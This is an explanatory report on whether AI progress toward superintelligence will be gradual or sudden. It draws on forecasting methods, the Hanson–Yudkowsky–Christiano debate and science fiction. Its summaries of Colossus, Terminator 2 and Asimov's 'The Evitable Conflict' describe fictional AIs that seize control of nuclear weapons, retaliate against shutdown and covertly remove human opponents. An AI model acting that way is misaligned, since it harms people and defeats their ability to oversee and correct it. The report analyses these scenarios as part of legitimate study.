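# Gradual or sudden AI progress in forecasts and in fiction

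## What do gradual and sudden AI progress mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved at chess, translation, programming and many other tasks over several decades, and most people who write about the future expect them to keep improving. These writers disagree about whether progress will be gradual or sudden. If progress is gradual, each new system improves on the last by about as much as expected from past trends, whether the trend is slow or fast. If progress is sudden, a new system is well above the trend, with years of expected improvement happening at once. Researchers call such a jump a discontinuity.

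Anyone who describes future AI, in a forecast or a novel, has to choose between gradual and sudden progress, and the choice affects how much warning the people in the description get. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists what a discontinuity would make more likely. One party might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to overpower everyone else. A single deployment might matter more than all the others, and other very abrupt surprises might follow. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which most definitions take to be AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work about as well as people can.

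Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters distinguish takeoff from "timelines", the number of years until a milestone such as AGI. Someone can expect AGI in 2060 and a one-week takeoff, or AGI in 2028 and a twenty-year takeoff.

### Speed, continuity and the number of leaders

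Arguments about takeoff often conflate three questions: how fast AI improves, whether its progress departs from the previous trend, and whether one group or many are in the lead.

AI progress can be both fast and continuous. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose the best model's horizon is one hour and doubles every four months. After four years it will have doubled twelve times, to 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. This progress is gradual by any reasonable standard, because no model beat the trend, but it is also fast enough to overturn most professions within those four years.

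AI progress can be continuous and still very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses a report that Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a quantity that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. According to the essay, he predicted that the transition would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. His model has no sudden jumps, but a 10,000-fold increase spread evenly over three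 years is more than twentyfold a year.

Progress can also be slow but come in jumps. If a field improves by 1% a year and a new method then adds 12% at once, that is more than a decade of progress, though hardly anyone outside the field will notice.

Many writers say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a LessWrong post, criticizes this usage with some justification. In a smooth takeoff, moderately capable AI is already helping to build better AI, so the end point may come sooner than it would if nobody put AI seriously to work on AI development until late. The word "slow" can therefore mislead people into thinking there is plenty of time. One commenter on the post pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. Another noted that progress can be smooth without being predictable,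 because many small innovations can add up to a smooth curve that nobody could have extrapolated if the rate of innovation varies unpredictably.

The number of leading AI developers is largely separate from the speed and continuity of progress, though both affect it. If a laboratory is six months ahead of its rivals and capability, on some measure, doubles every two years, its lead is about 19%. If capability doubles every four months, the same six months put it ahead by a factor of 2.8. A discontinuity can give one group a large lead overnight, but if the group publishes its breakthrough, every competitor might copy it within weeks. A smooth trend might also end with a single leading firm because no other firm could pay for the computers. A story or forecast with "one dominant AI" may therefore involve either gradual or sudden progress.

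### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures how far a jump is above the trend by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. In its example, computer chess ratings rose fairly steadily until 2007 and then jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts measures a discontinuity. A researcher picks a metric, collects its record values over time, decides whether they follow a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculates the past rate of progress from that trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the old rate would have needed to reach the new value, minus the years that actually passed. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new machine that scores 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of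 progress at the old rate. Five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of at least ten years "substantial" and jumps of at least a hundred "large". It adds the word "robust" where a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to be meaningful.

Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, it counts no discontinuity if a metric stays flat for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one day. The method also excludes first appearances. For example, the first scooter of a new make takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress but is uninteresting.

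Choosing the trend takes the most judgement. Suppose a test score has doubled every two years, most recently from 8 to 16, and a new system then scores 128.

- Against the exponential trend, going from 16 to 128 takes three doublings (32, 64, 128). At two years each, that is 6 years of progress.
- Against a straight line, the score had been rising by 4 points a year. The gain is 112 points, and 112 divided by 4 is 28 years of progress.

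If the new system appeared one year after the old record, the discontinuity is 5 years if the earlier trend was exponential and 27 years if it was linear. Only the linear figure meets AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though the system and its score are the same in both cases. A long record of doublings would show that the trend was exponential, but the values 8 and 16 alone fit both curves equally well. AI Impacts says it leans towards the exponential in ambiguous cases, which makes jumps look smaller.

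How sudden an advance looks can depend on the trend it is measured against. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace's report on AI Impacts' historical search, describes the Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a finite date, and against that trend the ship was 11 to 13 years ahead.

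The choice of metric matters about as much. A new cotton gin might greatly increase the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day but do little for the value of cotton. The first transatlantic telegraph was an enormous jump in speed for short messages, but it transmitted so slowly that, by Grace's reckoning, a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. For AI, many analysts use a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Others prefer the time horizon. A new model can be on trend by one measure and well above trend by another, so whether AI has jumped depends on the measure.

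### Takeoff by the clock and by the economy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by the time between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, without reference to past trends. In AI Impacts' summary of his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff of three weeks does not clearly fit any of these categories.

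Bostrom's clock is easy to understand, but it is hard to say when it should start, because an AI system can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be far better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough in all circumstances for the authorities to let them on the road. When a system finally matches humans at its worst skill, it will have long since passed them at its best ones, so two observers could start the clock years apart.

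Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual progress, proposed a test that avoids the phrase "human level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing by 3% a year takes more than 23 years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore involves much faster economic growth than people are used to, which those who hear the word without the definition usually miss.

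*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a problem with Christiano's test. AI might advance steadily while its share of the economy stays too small to affect total output much until late. Suppose, for illustration, that world output is 100, the part driven by AI is 0.05 and grows tenfold every year, and the rest grows by 3% a year. Output in successive years is then 100, 103.5, 111, 159 and 613. The AI part grew at the same rate throughout, but total output nearly quadrupled in the final year with no four-year doubling before it, so the test classifies this progress as fast.

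Part of the difficulty is that Bostrom's definition concerns how fast AI's capabilities grow, whereas Christiano's concerns how fast AI changes the world. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff. They can differ by years if companies are slow to adopt what laboratories build. The table applies all three definitions to three imagined futures.

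| Imagined future | Years of past progress in one step (AI Impacts) | Clock time to superintelligence (Bostrom) | Order of output doublings (Christiano) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves on trend for thirty years after reaching human level, and economic growth rises a little each year | No discontinuity | Slow | Slow |
| AI improves on trend but covers the same distance in eighteen months; firms hardly use it until the end, when output doubles within a year | No discontinuity | Moderate | Fast |
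| One new design brings forty years of progress at once and reaches human level; superintelligence takes thirty more years, and economic growth rises a little each year | Discontinuity of about forty years | Slow | Slow |

Two people could both describe the second future accurately, one as gradual and the other as fast, and spend an evening disagreeing.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The oldest argument for expecting dramatic AI progress is from 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival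 depends on building such a machine early, so he was not writing as an alarmist. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea that later writers called the singularity.

Current writers use "recursive self-improvement" for the mechanism in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is the runaway acceleration that this loop might cause. The acceleration is uncertain because Good's argument gives a reason to think that each generation could design a better one, but doesn't specify how much better or whether the next design would take a day or a decade. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, began his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* from Good's paragraph and recast it as an open question about the returns on reinvested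 thinking. He treated it as a further question whether such an explosion would be local to one project or distributed over many.

AI Impacts points out that an intelligence explosion need not, strictly, be a discontinuity. In a feedback loop, each step comes only a little faster than the one before, so no single step departs far from the trend. If the steps speed up enough, though, the difference would hardly matter to people living through them. Someone can therefore accept Good's argument and still forecast gradual progress, as this report uses the term.

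### Forecasts, scenarios and novels

People put these ideas into three kinds of writing, each with its own relation to the truth.

A numerical forecast answers a question with a date, a quantity or a probability. The forecaster claims that the figure is a fair summary of the evidence, so about one in five of the events to which she gives a 20% chance should happen. One surprising outcome does not refute her, but a long record of outcomes can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for RAND, an American research organisation; language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. It cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.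 Different framings of the same definition could move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Neither date shows how gradual progress would be, since AI could reach the 2047 milestone through steady improvement or through a sudden jump in 2046.

A scenario is a dated narrative of one possible future, written by analysts so that readers can check it against events. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is the best known. Its writers claim that its events are consistent with one another and that the whole is likely enough, or serious enough, to deserve preparation. They do not claim that everything in it will happen, and a story with dozens of dated events is almost certain to get some wrong. Sarma and colleagues compare such scenarios with military planning, where planners prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. They recommend reading numerical forecasts the same way. That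 is sensible advice for a ministry, but it can also excuse a poor forecast, so readers should still check a scenario's dates against what happens.

The events in a novel or screenplay are true within the story because the author put them there, and the author does not claim that they will happen. Any claim the author makes about the real world is looser, perhaps that people would behave this way if such a machine existed, or that such a machine is conceivable. If the year in which a novel is set arrives without the robots it describes, that does not show that the novelist made a mistake.

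Fiction also rarely contains the figures needed for AI Impacts' method or Christiano's test. A plot usually indicates how much time passes, so Bostrom's definition is often the only one a reader can apply. Even then, how sudden the change seems can depend on the story's point of view. A superintelligence may seem sudden to a character who learns of it from the morning news, even if the engineers who built it had watched progress continue as expected for ten years.

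## How has fiction pictured the arrival of powerful AI?

Novelists were writing about machines that outgrow their makers more than ninety years before Good described an intelligence explosion, and they have never agreed on how fast it would happen. In some stories the machine wakes as soon as someone throws a switch, while in others the change takes decades and the characters barely notice it. Writers often choose the pace more to suit the plot than to reflect what they expect of real machines, though two science fiction writers, Vernor Vinge and Ted Chiang, have also argued in essays about what real machines would do.

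### Sudden awakenings

In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story about a page long, engineers have wired together the computers of ninety-six billion planets. Dwar Ev solders the last connection and throws the switch. A colleague then asks whether there is a God, a question no single machine could answer. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. When Dwar Ev lunges for the switch, a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

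In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer", a computer network becomes a god within seconds while trillions of people watch live. Brown leaves out what happens before and after. Connecting ninety-six billion planets must have taken a very long time. Somebody presumably connected two of them, then ten, then a million, and could have asked the network at any stage whether there is a God. Wondering what the half-finished network was like spoils the ending, because the story only works if the machine is inert until the final solder joint and divine immediately afterward.

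Two years later Isaac Asimov used nearly the same plot but stretched it over trillions of years. In "The Last Question" (1956), people ask a series of increasingly powerful computers the same question until the last computer, alone after the stars have gone out, finds the answer and says "Let there be light". The editor Jim Baen recalled in his afterword to *Answer* that he first thought the two were the same story, then decided they only shared a plot. Much of the difference is pace. Brown's machine becomes a god before anyone can object, which is frightening, while Asimov's computers have looked after people for so long that the ending is almost consoling.

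D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) begins roughly where Brown's story ends. Charles Forbin, a computer scientist, tells the President that a machine to control the country's nuclear missiles is ready. The President gives it control and announces it to the world. Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. In Joseph Sargent's 1970 film, the two computers start with 2 × 1 = 2 and quickly move on to mathematics that nobody can follow. When the governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile, and the governments restore the link.

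Jones's novel and Sargent's film both skip the years spent building Colossus, so they show no warning signs from that time. Nobody explains why Colossus turned out so capable. In the film, Forbin can only suggest that it may be "built better than we thought". A small group of scientists and officials notice what is happening. The public hears that a missile went off course in a test and that a meteorite hit a Siberian town, and learns the truth when Colossus addresses the world.

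Much of the speed in *Colossus* comes from a human decision. The President gave up control of the missiles at the start and could not take it back, so the machine didn't have to be much cleverer than Forbin to rule the world. The story would go almost the same way if the machine's intelligence had grown slowly for twenty years beforehand. It is a thriller because people and the machine act on different timescales. In the film, the governments plan to replace the missiles' triggers with fakes over three years. Colossus has been watching, and it detonates two missiles as a lesson.

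The most famous AI awakening on film is in James Cameron's *Terminator 2* (1991). A robot from the future explains that Skynet, a military computer system, will go online on 4 August 1997, learn "at a geometric rate" and become self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators will panic and try to shut it down, and it will start a nuclear war. The film covers those twenty-five days in a few lines of dialogue, and only the operators notice what is happening, too late to stop it.

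Taken literally, the dialogue is compatible with gradual progress, because growing at a geometric rate means multiplying by the same factor in every equal interval. If Skynet's ability doubled every day, it would grow by a factor of about 33 million in twenty-five days without departing from its trend. The change seems sudden because Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14. The film's real discontinuity happens years earlier in a laboratory, where Miles Dyson, the engineer whose processor makes Skynet possible, works from a damaged chip that a Terminator brought back from 2029 to 1984. By AI Impacts' measure, the chip gives Dyson up to forty-five years of progress at once.

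The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 2* entry calls the film fundamentally an action thriller, and a sudden awakening suits a thriller well. It gives the plot a named enemy and a deadline, since Sarah Connor, the heroine, knows the month in which the bombs will fall. It also lets three people with explosives prevent the disaster, because everything depends on one project at one company. If a hundred firms had been edging towards Skynet for thirty years, destroying one laboratory would not have prevented it. Any sequel about a war with the machines had to undo the victory. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the raid on the laboratory did prevent Skynet, but another military AI, Legion, took its place.

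Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) opens with an awakening as fast as Brown's. Human researchers in a remote laboratory are restoring programs from an archive billions of years old. A mind in the archive is coming to life, and Vinge writes that each hour is longer for it than all the time before. This mind is the Blight, a galaxy-destroying entity that the researchers "unknowingly triggered", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* entry. A few of them understand in time to get a ship away. Because the Blight is ancient and only needs restoring, Vinge never has to show anyone developing it.

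In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vernor Vinge had to explain why the Blight, a superhuman intelligence, doesn't win early in the story. He divided the galaxy into Zones of Thought, regions with different limits on what minds and machines can do. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he called this a "magical assumption" that makes superhuman intelligence impossible in some parts of space. The ship can land on a planet of dog-like creatures with medieval technology, where the Blight is weakest, so the plot can proceed at the pace of its human and dog-like characters.

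### Gradual arrivals

If AI improves gradually, no single day brings a large change. A writer who wants to show this progress needs a character with a reason to notice it and a form that can cover a long period.

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a hidden country where the authorities jail him and confiscate his watch. He later learns of a book, written some four centuries earlier, in which a local scholar argued that machines evolve as animals do, only much faster. The scholar feared the speed at which machines were turning into something else, not any machine that then existed. He expected people to go along with the change because they already spent their days feeding and tending their engines and would find each further step convenient. His supporters won a civil war and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

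The powerful machines in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* never arrive, because one man extrapolates a trend and persuades his country to stop developing machines. Butler passes over the war in a few lines and never has to imagine a thinking machine. A treatise can cover a thousand years in a paragraph, which no scene between characters can do, but the three chapters on machines read like a treatise as a result.

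In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the change is over before anyone investigates it. By 2052, four computers called the Machines run the world economy. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, worries about small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is behind schedule. He visits each region to ask the people in charge about them, but none is alarmed. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines are easing their opponents out of influential jobs because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. Byerley and Calvin realize that control has passed from humans to computers, but they can't say in which year it happened. Asimov doesn't need to say either, because he tells the story as a detective story, which can start from the clues and leave out the event.

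Asimov also has a character explain where the Machines came from. Mathematicians spent several years designing an artificial brain that could do similar design work, used it to design a better one, and repeated the process until they had completed ten steps. This is recursive self-improvement, described fifteen years before Good's paper. Asimov presents it as engineering history, and it does not lead to an intelligence explosion.

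Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows its characters for more than a decade. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, takes a job training "digients", software creatures that a company sells as virtual pets. They learn to talk and then, slowly, to want things. The company closes, most customers lose interest, and the digients' virtual world becomes obsolete. By the end the creatures are something like adolescents, and hardly anyone cares about them except the few people still raising them. Chiang moves ahead by months or years at a time and skips most of the technical progress in the wider world.

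Ted Chiang told the Los Angeles Review of Books, in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that he asks whether an idea that keeps coming back to him might illuminate a philosophical question. The interviewer's example of a question in his work is what care we owe an artificial being. Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* ties that care to pace. Ana, a character in the novella, concludes that the common sense people gain from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to develop, because experience can't be compressed. If she is right, nobody can raise a mind overnight, and a version of the story that lasted one weekend would contradict its own premise. The slow pace makes the story less dramatic. It has no villain, and the nearest thing to a climax is a decision about how to pay for a software upgrade.

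Vinge himself wrote one of the best-known gradual stories, *Rainbows End* (2006). Noahpinion, an economics blog, observed in 2026 that AI in most of his fiction becomes godlike almost instantly after it crosses some threshold. *Rainbows End* instead takes place in a San Diego of 2025 where most people wear computers in their clothes and contact lenses that overlay images on the world. Robert Gu, a famous poet, has lost years to Alzheimer's disease. A new treatment cures him, and he has to go back to school with teenagers to learn how to live in the present.

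Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* makes gradual change visible through Robert Gu, who recovers from Alzheimer's and encounters twenty years of new technology in a week. His neighbours adapted to each innovation as it came, so none of it seems remarkable to them. The technique is at least as old as "Rip Van Winkle". Steady improvement in wearable computers doesn't supply a plot, so Vinge builds one around a conspiracy over a mind-control technology. One of the conspirators' hired agents is an online figure called Rabbit. Vinge never settles whether Rabbit is an AI, so powerful AI may have arrived before the end of the novel without any of the characters being sure of it.

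### The difficulty of writing past superintelligence

Vinge's reasons for not depicting what follows an AI takeoff go back to the start of his career. "Bookworm, Run!", which he sold to the magazine *Analog* in the 1960s, was about raising intelligence by connecting a brain to computers. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to have this done. When he tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, turned it down. LessWrong's *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's account of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He thought writers could only lead up to the moment when such minds appear.

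Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) popularised the term "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the direction of progress. He wrote that writers of hard science fiction, the kind that respects known science, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place incomprehensible developments millions of years ahead, but honest extrapolation now put them within decades. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

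Vinge's essay describes both gradual and sudden progress. He expected observable symptoms before the Singularity, such as the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He also thought that people working closely with computers might reach superhuman ability more easily than machines alone, an idea close to the world of his later novel *Rainbows End*. The Singularity itself, he wrote, would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and might surprise even the researchers, who would have thought they were only adjusting some parameters. He offered only analogies for what would happen a day or a month later.

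His argument for the wall is that superintelligence differs in kind from other inventions. He told Lightspeed that a time traveller could explain the present to Mark Twain in a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky drew from this the idea that a character cannot be much smarter than the author, because the author would have to be that smart to know what the character would do. For example, a novelist could choose a grandmaster's winning move only if the novelist were able to find it.

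Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly. It argues that Campbell had published stories about spaceflight decades before NASA existed and about atomic bombs before 1945, so ignorance shouldn't stop writers here either. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a writer can describe a rocket from outside, whereas a story told from inside a superior mind needs that mind's thoughts. The post makes a better comparison with animal senses. People don't know what it is like to be a dog, but they can find out a good deal about what a dog perceives and write about that.

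Writers can also portray a superhuman mind by making it think faster than a person. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight. An ordinary author can portray weak superhumanity because, as the novelist Larry Niven remarked in a comment cited by LessWrong, a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This may help to explain why fictional AIs so often resemble quick, well-informed people.

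The other solutions on Vinge's list involve stopping progress. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he mentioned a disaster that throws civilisation back to a level readers can follow, and called his Zones "a very tunable restriction on progress". He added that in much hard science fiction a reader can spot the device that keeps the background intelligible, often by keeping superintelligences offstage. If a story set in the year 3000 has no superintelligence, readers therefore may not be able to infer anything about whether its author expects one.

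Damien Broderick, another novelist who has written about the Singularity (he calls it the Spike), went further than Vinge. Broderick (2012) raised the possibility that there will be no human history for fiction or futurism to model, in which case the gap in the stories would be accurate.

The nine linked stories in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follow three generations of one family through the arrival of powerful AI and beyond it. Everyone notices the change throughout and complains about it. Manfred Macx starts out giving away business ideas for free and keeping half his memory in his glasses. By the time his grandson is grown, machines have dismantled the inner planets for material to compute with, and they run an economy in which unmodified human beings can't take part.

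Stross conveys acceleration mostly by skipping years between the stories. The reader has to catch up after each gap, which gets harder because later gaps hold more change than earlier ones. If the pace of change doubled every ten years, the sixth decade would contain thirty-two times as much change as the first. Stross also interrupts the action with short bulletins on the state of the solar system, which give figures of a kind few novels include. One compares the thinking power that newborn babies add to the world each day with what chip factories add, a trend that no character could observe directly.

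Vinge told Lightspeed that Stross's *Accelerando* was probably the most courageous walk into the Singularity anyone had written. He added that Stross conceded that, by the time the book reaches the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming the real thing would be like that. Even this book keeps its superintelligences largely offstage. It skips the inner life of the machines that took over and stays with a family and what appears to be a robot cat, characters readers can still understand.

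Vinge thought futures without a sudden Singularity were also worth writing about. In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he presented the Singularity as one scenario among several and listed fiction that illustrated them. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set in a future where computing levelled off thousands of years earlier. He told Lightspeed that anyone with a firm idea of the future should also work out a plausible account in which it doesn't happen.

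### Chiang's case against self-improving machines

Chiang doesn't believe in the runaway. His *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) compares the argument for an intelligence explosion with St Anselm's eleventh-century proof of God. Anselm reasoned that God is the greatest being we can imagine, that a God who doesn't exist would be less great than one who does, and that God therefore exists. Critics reply that defining something can't make it exist. Good's argument also starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine, and Chiang thinks this definition already contains too much of the conclusion.

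His technical example was the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. A compiler can translate its own code, and if it is good at producing fast programs, the new copy will run faster than the old one. But if the new copy then translates the same code, it produces a program identical to itself, so there is no further gain until somebody thinks of a better way to write compilers.

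Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement exists, but as something human civilisation does as a whole. People invent tools for thinking, such as writing and better numerals, and later people use these to invent more. Nobody does this alone, and he sees no reason to expect that a single machine as clever as one person would. If he is right, a realistic story would involve many minds over a long time, which is close to the story he had already written about the digients.

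Jetse de Vries, a fellow science fiction writer, replied the following month in *Until Its Time Comes*. He agreed with most of this, including the point about civilisation, though he added that computers won't make themselves smarter on their own. But he thought the essay as a whole failed because of a single assumption, and quoted the proverb that there is more than one way to Rome.

Chiang's examples don't rule out at least two other ways that AI could improve AI. A compiler applies a fixed procedure, so repeating the procedure gives nothing new. But a program that could propose changes to AI systems, test them and keep those that worked would be doing what human researchers do, and human researchers make progress. Even if Chiang is right that improvement takes thousands of minds that build on one another's results, AI might supply those minds. Training one human researcher takes decades,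 but a company that had a program able to do a researcher's job could run thousands of copies of it at once. Chiang could answer that a thousand copies of one mind don't have the variety of a thousand people, and perhaps that they would still have to wait for experiments in the physical world. Both are reasons to expect the process to be slower than in Good's argument, but neither shows that it can't happen.

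A novelist can also reach Vinge's outcome without runaway progress. Noahpinion argued in 2026 that AI would come to look like a god within our lifetimes just by continuing to improve at its existing rate, and that this might be hard to tell from an intelligence explosion. In a story based on this idea, AI would advance visibly over a long period, with no sudden turning point, and the ending could still be as strange as any of Vinge's.

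### Films and novels of 2025 and 2026

Recent films have mostly kept to short timescales. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI called the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one after another, and the heroes have days to stop it. In Gore Verbinski's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, released in American cinemas in 2026, a man from the future walks into a Los Angeles diner and recruits the customers to prevent an AI catastrophe, and they have one night to do it. Like *Terminator 2*, both films give a few people a deadline and a target they can reach.

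Two novels from 2025 begin after people have come to rely on AI and find their drama in one failure, much as Asimov did in his story about surplus steel. Neither plot depends on a machine becoming conscious. Bruce Holsinger's *Culpability* is about a family whose self-driving minivan kills two people in a crash. Holsinger explores whether the blame lies with the teenager at the wheel, his distracted parents or the people who designed the car. In Ray Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried*, voters and officials in European countries have deliberately handed the job of prime minister to AI systems.

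Famous films and novels are a poor guide to how often fiction shows AI arriving suddenly or gradually, since Skynet becoming self-aware at 2:14 a.m. is easier to remember than ten years of software upgrades. A proper count would need a large sample that includes forgotten works, and a rule for when the arrival of AI begins and ends. That rule would be hard to write, because Skynet's arrival takes one minute if it means becoming self-aware, twenty-five days if it starts when the system goes online, and thirteen years if it starts with the chip that reached Dyson's company from the future.

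## Why do forecasters disagree about a sudden jump?

Forecasters disagree about the pace of AI progress almost as widely as novelists do, even though novelists can choose a pace to suit the plot. Both sides of the main dispute agree that AI could one day far exceed human ability and that this could end very badly, but they disagree about the last few years before such AI arrives. Some expect slightly weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, while others expect the world to look much as usual until a single system transforms it.

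### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to arrive the way the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. People would invent and improve many things over decades or centuries, each invention would make others easier, and nobody could point to the day the revolution happened. Yudkowsky expected human-like AI to reach superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, as researchers added computing power and the AI added its own new abilities.

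Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be "uploads", human brains copied into computers. That now looks unlikely, because machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. His comparison with economic history doesn't depend on uploads, and Christiano used it ten years later.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that progress will probably be gradual because a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is a little less intelligent. That AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so companies and governments will build it and use it. By the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrives, its predecessors will have transformed the world.

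The argument also applies to earlier generations of AI. Suppose each generation has 80% of the effect of the next one and arrives six months before it. Five generations before the last, or two and a half years earlier, AI would already have about a third of its final economic effect, which nobody could overlook. But if each generation had only 5% of the effect of the next, the second-to-last would have a minor effect and the one before it almost none. Most of the dispute is about which figure is closer to the truth.

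Christiano turned his view into the test based on world output, predicting that output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The two views call for different preparations. If several years of obvious upheaval come first, researchers can try out safety methods on AI that is not quite human-level, and governments will have time to react, though so many companies and states will be involved that nobody will be in control. If the jump is sudden, researchers will need to have safety methods ready beforehand, and they won't have tested them on anything similar. A single project could then determine whether the outcome is good or bad, depending on how careful it is.

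### Which measure to plot

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat, reproduced in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mostly accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but called it a "massively invalid reasoning step" to conclude that this AI would have nearly the same effect.

Yudkowsky's comparison was the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. An almost critical reactor existed about an hour before the critical one, and earlier experiments with nuclear materials hadn't produced much power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed of their successful plane. He also asked for an example of a forerunner of Amazon that shared 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today.

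Yudkowsky concluded that people can nearly always find a smooth trend afterwards, once they know what to plot. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but the second rise comes as a shock because nobody has an IQ test for machines yet. Yudkowsky's real example is AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind mastered the board game Go. Most of its parts were familiar to AI researchers, but it still broke the trend in Go-playing strength.

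Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Amazon is valuable largely because it beat its competitors, so a rival with 95% of its ideas may be worth almost nothing even though customers could buy books from it nearly as easily. The difference in value reflects how profits are divided and is little evidence of how suddenly online shopping improved. Go programs had few paying customers, so a possible advance could go unmade until a rich company took an interest. Christiano's argument is about abilities that many people are already trying to sell, where a neglected improvement is much less likely.

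The Chicago reactor is a better example of a sudden jump, because competition can't remove a physical threshold. But its history doesn't show whether AI has such a threshold.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence has such a threshold is our species. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment. Astral Codex Ten adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The second increase led to language, mathematics and spaceships, whereas the first only produced a somewhat cleverer monkey.

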